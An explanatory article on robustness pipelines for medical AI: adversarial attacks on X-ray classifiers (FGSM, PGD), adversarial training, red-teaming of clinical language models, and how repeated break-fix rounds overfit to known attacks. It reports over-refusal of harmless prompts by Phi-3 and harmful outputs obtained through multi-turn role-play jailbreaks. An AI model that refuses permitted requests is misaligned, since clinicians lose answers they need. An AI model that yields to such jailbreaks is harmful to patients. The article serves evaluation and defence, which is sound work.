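# Testing medical AI by repeated validation, attack and defence: how the pipelines work and how they overfit to known attacks

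## Medical AI models, attacks on them and measures of robustness

Medical AI models learn from past patient data to do clinical tasks, such as spotting pneumonia on an X-ray or answering a doctor's question about a drug. Before a hospital relies on a model, the model's developers measure how often it is right on ordinary patients. Some developers also attack the model by altering or choosing inputs to make it fail. They then add a defence, such as retraining or an output filter, and test again, often for several rounds.

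The examples use two imaginary models, a chest X-ray classifier and a clinical language model. The classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs a score for "pneumonia" and a score for "no pneumonia". The language model takes in a written question, sometimes with part of a patient's record, and writes an answer. The classifier is simple to check because each test image has a label to compare with the output. The language model writes free text, so a person or a second model, called the judge, has to decide whether an attack on it worked.

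### Training, tuning and test data

The developers of the X-ray classifier divide their patients into three groups. They use the training data to set the network's parameters, the internal numbers that turn pixels into scores. They use the tuning data to choose between versions of the model, which may differ in how long they were trained or how high a score counts as pneumonia. They use the test data to measure the finished model. The test patients need to be separate from the tuning patients because the developers chose the version that did best on the tuning patients, and part of that success will be luck.

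Test patients may come from the same hospital as the training patients (internal testing) or from somewhere else (external testing). External testing is much harder to pass because hospitals differ in their patients, machines and practices. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) states that accuracy on suitable external data tends to be lower than accuracy in the tuning step, often by a lot.

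The word "validation" causes confusion because in machine learning it means tuning a model, while in medicine and everyday speech it means checking that a finished product works. Kim and colleagues read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word only for tuning, 74 only for testing, and 9 for both. So "we validated the model on 500 patients" can describe either an independent test or the use of those patients' data to choose the model.

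Official documents also disagree on what "validation" means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers the medical sense. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines validation as showing with objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and the agency asks manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA still planned to issue a final version in April 2026. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for the field that extracts numerical measurements from medical images, uses the machine-learning sense, in which the "validation set" is the tuning data. From here on, "validation" means measuring performance on ordinary, unattacked cases, and data used to choose between versions are always called tuning data.

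### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. It is trivially easy to refute if, for example, the attacker may replace an X-ray with a black rectangle.

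An attacker may want any wrong output or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong output. A threat model for the X-ray classifier might count only missed pneumonias as successful attacks, not false alarms.

For images, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the change to any single pixel but allows every pixel to change at once. An ordinary 8-bit greyscale image has brightness levels from 0 to 255. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used a budget of ε = 4/255 on small medical images, which lets each pixel become up to four levels brighter or darker. A radiologist would be unlikely to notice a change that small. If δ (delta) is the whole pattern of changes, the rule is ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where the left side is the largest change to any one pixel.

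Text has no such measure, so the threat model for the clinical language model has to define the limit in words, for example by allowing the attacker to rephrase a question in any way that leaves the correct answer the same.

The pixel budget is a narrow notion of attack, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats imperfectly. They argue, reasonably, that a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. However, a model that passes the test may still fail against those attacks.

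Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the complete model, including its parameters. One with black-box access cannot see inside the model but may be able to submit inputs and look at the outputs. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a "gray-box" attacker, who has the full model while building an attack generator but doesn't need it to run the generator, and a "no-box" attacker, who cannot submit even one query. A no-box attacker can still train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope that the same altered images cause errors in the real one. This is called a transfer attack, and it succeeds often enough to be a practical concern.

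Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

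White-box attacks on images, like training, use the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it.

The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

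$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can do harm because they add up. In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, the score can shift by ε·m·n, and n is large. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 50,176), an invented average weight of 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the score moves by about 7.9, although no pixel moves by more than 1.6% of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but they are apparently close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. With a larger budget of 0.25, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits. FGSM is meant to be quick, and *Towards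 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was not designed to find the best possible attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. After each step, the attacker moves any pixel that has gone past the budget back to the limit (the "projection") and recomputes the gradient at the new image. Where the search ends can depend on where it starts, so testers usually start it from random points within the budget and keep the worst result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher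 loss could exist where the search did not reach.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The "max" part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss on one image x, with label y, as large as possible. 𝔼 is the average of that worst loss over the patients the model will be used on (𝒟). The "min" part is the training, which chooses the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible. In practice, developers take a batch of X-rays, run PGD on each against the current model, update the parameters on the altered images, and go on to the next batch. They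 have to compute new attacks each time because the model keeps changing.

If the inner maximum were exact, a small enough value would guarantee that no permitted change could raise the loss much. PGD only approximates the maximum, so developers get a model that resists the attacks PGD finds, with some evidence but no guarantee that it resists others. Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

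Adversarial training makes networks much more robust to attacks on medical images, but it can also make them much less accurate on unattacked ones. Mouton and colleagues trained networks on five sets of small images, including CT slices, tissue slides and chest X-rays, and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, at ε = 4/255. Under attack, ordinary networks scored 0.04% or less, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. On unattacked images, adversarial training lowered scores by about 2 to 12 percentage points. For tissue slides, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell from 88.55% to 76.08%, a loss that a hospital expecting no attacks might well find unacceptable.

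### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of cases a model still gets right when the tester attacks every case. Suppose the X-ray classifier is right on 180 of 200 test images, an ordinary accuracy of 90%. Two attacks each turn 40 of the 180 correct answers into errors, with 20 images in common. Each attack alone would leave 140 correct, or 70%. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so the tester should count an image as wrong if either attack succeeds. Together the attacks cause 60 errors, which leaves 120 correct answers and a robust accuracy of 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count. The result is still an upper bound, because a better attack could cause more errors.

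Attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the model fail, and testers can calculate it per attempt or per question. Suppose a tester tries four rewordings of each of 50 questions on the clinical language model, and the judge rates 30 of the 200 answers as harmful. The success rate per attempt is 15%. If those 30 answers came from 20 different questions, the success rate per question is 40%. The per-question rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it tends to rise with the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts each question got.

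Both measures depend on how hard the tester tried. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fixed, knowing how the defence works. A non-adaptive attack takes no account of the defence. Suppose the developers put a detector in front of the X-ray classifier to reject altered images. Plain PGD is non-adaptive because it looks only for changes that fool the classifier. An adaptive attack looks for changes that also get past the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but very weak evidence of robustness, because existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. Adaptive attackers have also broken defences in medical imaging.

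### Who would attack a medical model

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) lists several motives for attacks. Someone might tamper with a scan to support an insurance claim, hurt a patient or cause political turmoil. They might also hold a hospital's scans to ransom by altering an unknown number of them. A patient might exaggerate a fracture to get treatment ahead of people who need it more. Dong and colleagues think money is the biggest incentive, because health insurance fraud is already common.

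Invisible pixel changes suit some of these attack scenarios better than others. A fraudster who wants to use a brain scan as proof of a lesion needs a lesion that doctors can see. A perturbation within a small ε helps an attacker only where the model's output matters and nobody looks closely at the image, as in automated reimbursement or software that sorts the queue.

The attacker also needs access to the images and some knowledge of the model. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network of scanners, workstations and a central store. Levy and colleagues describe how an attacker could get in through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or physical access to the equipment. The attacker could get the model by buying the commercial product and extracting it, or could train a substitute on similar data, though an attack developed on the substitute may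 not transfer to the real model.

Doubts about whether these attacks are practical deserve some weight. People long thought of PACS networks as closed and secure. Dong and colleagues, whose survey is about such attacks, say the white-box setting doesn't reliably reflect the real world and admit that it is hard to imagine how anyone would carry out the attacks on complex diagnostic systems. They consider attackers who can make few or no queries more realistic.

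Levy and colleagues respond by citing data breaches. More than 500 healthcare organisations reported one in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people, and a billion medical images from PACS networks were exposed the following year. These breaches show that the networks are not closed, but not quite that the attacks are practical, because copying images out of a hospital is easier than changing one in place before the model reads it. Levy and colleagues recommend hardening the network and signing images digitally so that software can detect any later change. The standard file format for scans already supports these signatures.

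By contrast, an attacker can access the clinical language model through ordinary use if patients or staff can type into it.

### Worst-case errors without an attacker

A developer who agrees with the sceptics still has a reason to run attacks, because ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a test on a million inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. An attacker searches for such failures deliberately. If a capable attacker cannot cause an error, accidental variation is unlikely to cause one either.

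Random noise cannot replace that search, because its effects on the model's score mostly cancel out. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed images. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the images that FGSM had altered, about as many as a network trained without the noise.

However, this argument covers only variation within the threat model. A patient who sits at an angle, or a new X-ray machine, changes pixels by far more than 4/255. Mouton and colleagues tested whether resistance to tiny hostile changes helps with large accidental ones by blurring, compressing and otherwise degrading their test images. On retinal scans, balanced accuracy was 27.72% for the ordinary network and 60.90% for the adversarially trained one. On tissue slides, it was 24.89% and 45.78%, respectively. On chest X-rays, however, the adversarially trained network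 did not perform best. All of these were artificial changes to images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers have not yet tested images from an independent source.

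## How a validation, attack and defence pipeline works

A robustness test gives developers a list of cases where the model failed. In a pipeline, they use those failures to change the model, then validate and attack the changed model to see whether the change helped. Each pass through this sequence is a round. The developers also need rules for when to release the model, run another round or give up.

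### One round as an algorithm

Let M<sub>0</sub> be the original model and M<sub>t</sub> the model at the start of round t, so that the first round has t = 0. "Model" here covers everything between the input and the output, including any detector or filter. A round has seven steps:

1. The evaluators run M<sub>t</sub> on ordinary cases and record its clean performance, C(M<sub>t</sub>).
2. The attackers build an attack set A<sub>t</sub> within the threat model, run it on M<sub>t</sub> and record the robust performance, R(M<sub>t</sub>).
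3. The attackers collect the failures F<sub>t</sub>, which are the cases in A<sub>t</sub> where M<sub>t</sub> gave a wrong or harmful output.
4. The developers use F<sub>t</sub> to build a changed model, the candidate M<sub>t</sub>′.
5. The evaluators and attackers repeat steps 1 and 2 on the candidate.
6. If the candidate passes the acceptance rule, it becomes M<sub>t+1</sub>. If it fails, the developers go back to step 4 and revise the defence, up to an agreed number of times.
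7. Whoever is responsible for the decision releases the model, starts another round or stops.

A simple acceptance rule looks like this:

$$C(M_t') \ge C(M_0) - \tau \quad\text{and}\quad R(M_t') > R(M_t)$$

Here τ (tau) is the largest loss of clean performance that the developers will tolerate. The candidate must be more robust than the model it replaces and perform no more than τ below the original model on ordinary cases. The notation and rule are adapted from *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline for general-purpose language models. For release, the developers would also set a robustness target and require the model to pass a final test. They stop without releasing anything if no candidate satisfies the rule, or if they run out of rounds before reaching the target.

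The people at each step should see only the data they need:

| Step | Input | Output | Who does it | Data they may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | M<sub>t</sub>, ordinary cases | Clean performance | Evaluators | Tuning data |
| Attack | M<sub>t</sub>, threat model | A<sub>t</sub>, F<sub>t</sub>, robust performance | Attackers, plus a judge for free text | Training data to find failures for the developers; tuning data to measure robustness |
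| Defence | M<sub>t</sub>, F<sub>t</sub> | Candidate M<sub>t</sub>′ | Developers | Training data |
| Repeated validation and attack | M<sub>t</sub>′ | Clean and robust performance | Evaluators and attackers | Tuning data |
| Decision | Measurements and rules | Release, another round or a stop | Someone who did not build the defence | Results only |
| Final test | Model proposed for release | Performance to report | Independent testers | Test data and held-out attacks |

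Validation within a round uses tuning data because the results determine which candidate is kept. The pipeline uses the test patients' data and any held-out attacks only in the final test.

The attackers need two separate groups of patients. They attack the training patients' X-rays to give the developers examples to train on, and the tuning patients' X-rays to test whether the model has learned anything that carries over to new images. If the developers also trained the model on the tuning X-rays it got wrong, it could score well by memorising those images.

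### Choosing the attacks

The attack set that takes the least work is a fixed library, with the same altered images or written questions in every round. It makes rounds easy to compare, because any change in the score comes from the model or from chance, not from the attacks.

For images, however, such a library quickly becomes outdated. The attackers computed the altered pixels from the gradient of M<sub>0</sub>, and retraining changes the gradient. M<sub>1</sub> may therefore get all the old attacked images right and still fail on new ones made for it.

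Libraries of clinical questions go out of date too. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 46 participants tested four general-purpose language models in 12 groups, each with at least one clinician. They found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. Two to four months later, the organisers tried every prompt on every model. Many of the problems had disappeared, in some cases even on the model where they were first found. A developer who had repaired a model in the meantime could easily have wrongly credited the repair.

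An optimiser such as PGD avoids the ageing problem by generating new images for each model. It searches the same way each time, so a weakness that PGD is bad at finding can survive every round.

For the clinical language model, the attackers can use a second language model to write new questions and adapt them to the clinical model's answers. This produces the most varied attacks, but the scores are harder to compare because the attacks may be harder or easier from one round to the next, and every score depends on the judge. A small fixed library of attacks is still worth running alongside the new ones because it shows whether old failures have come back.

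### Retraining or adding a filter

In step 4, the developers can retrain the model or add a defence around the unchanged model. Retraining can remove the errors themselves, but it may reduce accuracy on clean data, as Mouton and colleagues found. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that adversarial training rarely restores a model's baseline performance.

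An added defence leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes one for medical images, called MedRDF. It makes several noisy copies of each image, runs the trained model on all of them and takes a majority vote. A hospital could use this with a commercial product it cannot retrain. However, the model keeps its original errors, and an attacker who gets past the vote can still exploit them.

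Filters also make it harder to tell which part of the system stopped an attack. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform that tests attack programs against defence programs around a shared language model. In a run of thirty attacks, a deliberately minimal defence achieved a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the language model refused all thirty requests by itself.

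Shen and colleagues therefore report a second rate that counts only the attacks the defence itself blocked or filtered. That rate was zero in this run. Their platform also runs blocked attacks on the language model without delivering the answer, which shows whether each attack was dangerous or harmless. Developers who add a filter to a clinical model need the same information, or they may pay for a filter that does nothing.

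### Setting the thresholds

The measure of clean performance has to reflect the errors that matter, so overall accuracy is a poor choice for the X-ray classifier. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, a fall of 8 percentage points in sensitivity (the share of pneumonias the model detects) lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, too little to have much effect on a rule based on accuracy.

If the developers allow a loss of 3 points, measuring every candidate against M<sub>0</sub> caps the total loss at 3 points. If they instead measured each candidate against the previous model, performance could fall by 9 points over three rounds without breaking the rule.

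Stopping rules vary. On the ACEA platform, whoever runs the test can choose to stop at a target attack success rate, a target defence rate, a run of consecutive wins or a set improvement over the starting point. The platform doesn't detect when scores have levelled off. Whatever rule they use, the developers should write it down before the first round, because scores fluctuate by chance and people who decide when to stop while watching them tend to stop on a lucky score.

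### Three rounds with the X-ray classifier

The numbers in this example are invented. The developers have 200 patients with pneumonia in their tuning set. Clean sensitivity is the share of these patients that the classifier flags from unaltered X-rays. Robust sensitivity is the share it flags after PGD has altered every X-ray within a budget of 4/255. The developers run PGD afresh on each version of the classifier.

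The developers set their rules in advance. Clean sensitivity may fall at most 3 points below M<sub>0</sub>, robust sensitivity must improve in every round, and they won't release a model with robust sensitivity below 60%. They may revise the defence once per round. They also count false alarms on healthy patients, and these stay within the limit throughout.

| Version | Clean sensitivity | Robust sensitivity | Decision |
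|---|---|---|---|
| M<sub>0</sub>, the original | 184 of 200 (92.0%) | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | Begin |
| First round, candidate | 182 (91.0%) | 90 (45.0%) | Accept as M<sub>1</sub> |
| Second round, candidate | 168 (84.0%) | 126 (63.0%) | Reject |
| Second round, revised | 179 (89.5%) | 110 (55.0%) | Accept as M<sub>2</sub> |
| Third round, candidate | 176 (88.0%) | 124 (62.0%) | Reject |
| Third round, revised | 180 (90.0%) | 108 (54.0%) | Reject and stop |

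In the first round, the developers retrain the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and attacked X-rays. Robust sensitivity rises by 40 points, but the classifier misses two more pneumonias on ordinary X-rays. Robust sensitivity is still below 60%, so the developers continue.

In the second round, the developers attack M<sub>1</sub> and retrain it only on attacked X-rays. The candidate meets the robustness target, but it misses 16 more pneumonias than M<sub>0</sub> on unaltered X-rays. These extra misses would occur in routine use, even if no one ever attacked the hospital. The developers reject the candidate and add unaltered X-rays back to the training data. The revised version is less robust but stays within the limit, so it becomes M<sub>2</sub>.

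In the third round, the first candidate reaches the robustness target, and its clean sensitivity is only 1.5 points below that of M<sub>2</sub>. But it is 4 points below that of M<sub>0</sub>, so the developers reject the candidate. The revised version catches more pneumonias on ordinary X-rays but is slightly less robust than M<sub>2</sub>. Neither candidate passes, so the pipeline stops. M<sub>2</sub> is the best model the developers have, but they cannot release it under their own rules.

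That decision rests on very few patients. The rejected third-round candidate missed the clean limit by two patients out of 200, or 1 percentage point, while a sensitivity near 90% measured on that many patients has a standard error of about 2 points. The developers reduce the noise somewhat by testing every version on the same patients, but testing on more patients would help more.

### Near cases

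A project counts as a pipeline only if it changes a model in response to failures and then attacks the changed model, with a real possibility of another round. Several common practices nearly meet these conditions.

A one-off robustness test covers only the first two steps. Mouton and colleagues, for example, attacked their finished networks but didn't repair them.

A run of adversarial training is a single defence within step 4, even though it loops through attacking the current model and updating it thousands of times. Nobody validates the model after each update or decides whether to keep it, and the attack method usually stays the same throughout. The resulting model still needs testing outside the training run.

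In a red-team audit, people look for failures by asking difficult or hostile questions. The audit may end with a report, without anyone fixing the failures. The workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues describe was an audit of this kind, although its participants played well-meaning clinicians instead of attackers. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a more systematic audit. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 clinical scenarios, and the team drew 690 of them at random. The method adds hostile variations of the prompts and scores the answers on seven dimensions. A developer could use either audit as steps 2 and 3 of a pipeline.

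Monitoring after deployment is closer to continued validation. After buying a new X-ray machine, for example, a hospital might track how often radiologists overrule the classifier. Nobody is deliberately attacking the model, and the model doesn't change unless someone acts on the results. If monitoring reveals a cluster of errors, the developers can use them to start a new round.

Some systems repeatedly repair each answer and never change the model. Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues tested this approach on 900 adversarial medical prompts in *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (2026). Two other language models scored each answer, one mainly for breaches of medical ethics and the other for safety risk. If either score was too high, the answering model received feedback and tried again, for up to five iterations. DeepSeek R1 met both thresholds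 on 94.2% of prompts and Med-PaLM on 91.8%.

These success rates need some caution because the same two evaluators wrote the feedback and decided whether the answer passed. The results mainly show that the models learned to satisfy those evaluators within a conversation. The counts are also inconsistent, since Ghafoor and colleagues list all 900 prompts as passing at one of the five iterations, yet report 52 failures for DeepSeek R1 and 74 for Med-PaLM. The procedure doesn't change the model between prompts, so it works as an output filter, which a developer could add in step 4 and then attack.

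### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used a full pipeline in 2024 for Phi-3, a family of general-purpose language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it together with ordinary data, and used quality and safety tests to choose a release candidate. A separate red team attacked that candidate, and the developers used its findings to assemble more data for the next round.

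The red team played two kinds of user. A "low-skilled adversary" asked directly for harmful content, while an "intermediate adversary" used well-known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The team tried both approaches in single prompts and longer conversations. It used software to send many prompts and score the answers, then checked the scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Haider and colleagues measured this on prompts the red team had used, and the red team's findings had guided the repairs. The figure is therefore good evidence that the developers fixed problems they knew about, but much weaker evidence about attacks they hadn't seen. When the red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, the model typically refused direct requests and resisted common tricks, but role-playing over several turns still led it to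 produce harmful content in all four languages tested.

The safety training also had a drawback similar to the X-ray classifier's loss of sensitivity on clean images. On a public test of refusals, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of harmful prompts and 12.4% of harmless ones. If a clinical model refused a harmless question, a nurse could be left without an answer about a dose. Haider and colleagues monitored quality throughout, but they don't give a numerical limit for such losses, the number of rounds they ran or their reason for stopping.

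### An automated pipeline with an explicit rule

Zheng and colleagues spell out these rules and automate almost the whole process. In each ReSI round, three attack programs target the current language model. GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful only if the answer gets the worst score. The system then runs short trials of different combinations of attacks and training methods, and fully trains the model with up to two of the most promising combinations.

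A candidate must reduce the attack success rate on a small set of requests kept out of training and stay within 3 points of M<sub>0</sub> on both following instructions and answering harmless requests. If a candidate refuses too many harmless requests, the system adds harmless look-alikes of the harmful prompts to the training data and tries again. The most improved candidate that passes becomes the next model. If none passes, the loop ends.

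The team ran the system on four models until no further candidate passed. One model went through three successful rounds, two went through two, and one went through a single round. The average success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that the team had kept out of training, fell from 86.01% to 31.45%.

The acceptance rule is less strict than it appears. The test of harmless requests has only 50 items, each worth 2 points, so the 3-point tolerance allows one extra refusal. On the usual safety test of 128 requests, one fewer successful attack counts as progress. The rule also doesn't protect abilities it doesn't measure. The model Ministral's accuracy on a test of scientific reasoning fell from 71.21% to 66.16%, which the rule couldn't detect because it didn't include a check of reasoning.

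Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the data used to select models overlaps with the final tests of harmless requests and instruction following, and with one of the attack tests, so those results are not independent. They don't list X-Teaming among these, which makes its result more trustworthy. They ran each comparison only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Medical systems

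SafeMed-R1, a Chinese-language medical model, went through some of the same steps. Ding, Bian and colleagues (*SafeMed-R1*, 2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B on clinician-checked exam questions and on material about safety and ethics. They then wrote about 10,000 adversarial medical questions, including requests for unauthorised prescriptions and for treatments that break guidelines. During reinforcement learning, the model answered these questions, a reward model scored the answers against medical-ethics criteria, and training favoured higher-scoring answers.

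The finished model did better on both safety and ordinary exam questions. On MedSafetyBench, a test of harmful medical requests where lower scores are safer, the average score was 1.33 for Qwen3-32B, 1.18 after the first training stage and 1.10 after training on the adversarial questions. About two-thirds of the improvement came in the first stage, before the adversarial questions were added. Average exam accuracy rose from 77.7% to 79.6%.

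SafeMed-R1 is best described as a single pass with a defence and a retest, not a loop. Ding and colleagues based the questions on known patterns of misuse rather than on failures they had found in the current model. They trained the model on these questions once and then evaluated it, with no rule for sending it back for another repair. The "multi-round" auditing mentioned in their paper refers to clinicians checking the training data.

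Most published medical work also seems to make a single pass, although this is based on a small number of papers, not a systematic count. The clearest exceptions are two experiments on medical images that repeated adversarial retraining for five iterations. Both used universal attacks, in which the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. Both tracked clean accuracy and the fooling rate, which is the share of images on which the pattern changes the model's output. The experiments were designed to study the effects of retraining, so they did not involve deciding whether to release a model.

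In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, retraining reduced the fooling rate on chest X-rays to 22.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* reports more mixed results across three types of image, although clean accuracy didn't change on any of them. On retinal scans, the fooling rate fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, but the model still classified about 40% of normal scans as diseased when they were attacked. The fooling rate hardly changed on photographs of skin lesions.

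On chest X-rays, the fooling rate fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but by the fifth iteration the model was classifying most of the attacked X-rays as normal. If an attacker's goal is to make the model miss pneumonia, this is the error they want.

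## What each stage feeds back to the others, and how this goes wrong

Information flows along four paths in a pipeline. The developers retrain the model on cases it got wrong, the attackers adapt to the changed model, the judge's verdicts guide both groups, and scores influence which defence people try next. Each of these can make the model more robust, but it can also raise the model's score without removing its errors.

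### From failures to retraining

Developers learn from failures what is missing from the training data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied this benefit over 20 rounds, whereas earlier projects had stopped after one to three and found less consistent benefits. In each round, people wrote examples meant to fool a language model that kept improving. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model. The test measured general ability, because nobody designed new attacks against the final models.

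Detailed reports of failures can also help developers repair one fault without causing another. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a pharmacy management program with ten known security holes. One AI agent broke into the program and reported how, and a second agent rewrote the code. By the fifth iteration, the repairs had a 90% success rate and the program still worked. In a comparison system without the attacker's reports, up to 60% of the cases were false successes, in which the attack failed because the repair had broken the program. The sample is small, but the comparison shows that a blocked attack does not prove that the repair was good.

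Retraining can go wrong when attacked examples crowd out ordinary ones. In *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random cancer case above a random case without cancer, which is 50% for guessing.

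With ordinary training, the AUC was 69.2% on clean images and 58.8% under PGD. Training only on attacked images gave 61.7% and 56.9%, so it reduced clean performance without any sign of better robustness. An equal mixture of clean and attacked images gave 65.7% and 59.6%. The best results, 69.3% and 67.8%, came from the same mixture with an extra loss term that favours image features strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

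On a second set of mammograms, from China, training only on attacked images cut the clean AUC from 64.9% to 45.5%, worse than guessing. Hao and colleagues suspect their datasets were too small for adversarial training to work well, a problem many medical developers will share. Their test attacks were also weak, with one hundredth of the budget used in training.

### Label leakage in mammography

The same group found a more deceptive failure when it trained on images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of neural network that learns to produce realistic images. Carey, in *Novel method aims to stop white-box, black-box attacks on AI diagnosis models*, describes how the attack inserted or removed tumour tissue in the same 4,346 mammograms. Hao and Wu presented the results at a radiology conference in 2023, and AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial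 attacks* reported these AUCs:

| Training | Standard test | Attacked test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, with GAN images | 41.2% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, with the group's correction | 63.0% | 63.7% |

The second classifier did worse than guessing on real mammograms, but a developer who looked only at its results on the attacked images would think it was almost perfect. Wu blamed label leakage, in which the training images contain a clue to the correct label that is unrelated to the disease.

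An earlier paper from the group, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, suggests where the clue could have come from. The researchers used one generator to make healthy mammograms look cancerous and another to make cancerous ones look healthy, then labelled each fake by its new appearance. If the later training images were made the same way, every fake labelled "cancer" came from one generator and every fake labelled "healthy" from the other. The classifier could have learned to recognise faint traces of each generator and ignored the breast tissue. This is an inference from the earlier design, but it would explain both numbers, because fake test images contain the traces and real mammograms don't.

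The group's correction, called label-independent data augmentation, made the two AUCs nearly equal. The evidence for it is still limited, because the figures come from a press report of a talk about data from one institution, and the paper by Hao and colleagues is about PGD noise instead.

The imaginary X-ray classifier could develop the same fault without a GAN. Its threat model counts only missed pneumonias, so the developers might attack only X-rays that show pneumonia. Every altered training image would then have the label "pneumonia", and the classifier could learn to treat the alteration as a sign of pneumonia. Its robust sensitivity would look excellent. Attacking some healthy X-rays as well would remove this clue from training and expose the fault in testing.

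### Forgetting and false alarms

Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. A neural network uses the same parameters for many cases, so changing them to fix the newest failures can bring back old ones. To measure this forgetting, the attackers can use their library of old attacks:

$$E_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attacks from round } j \text{ that version } i \text{ withstands}}{\text{all successful attacks from round } j}$$

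If E<sub>i,j</sub> falls as the version number i rises, the model is forgetting the attacks from round j.

Huang and colleagues measured this in a second experiment, on a guardrail that uses written rules to filter requests to a language model. They chose a model with weak safety training so that most of the protection would have to come from the guardrail. In each of four rounds, an automated attacker had up to 30 attempts per harmful request to get past the current guardrail. Another language model then analysed the successful attacks and wrote more general rules to block them.

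Later guardrails did better against the attacks from every earlier round, so there was no sign of forgetting. However, the system kept its old rules when it added new ones. A neural network is more likely to forget, because retraining overwrites the parameters that encoded the earlier repair.

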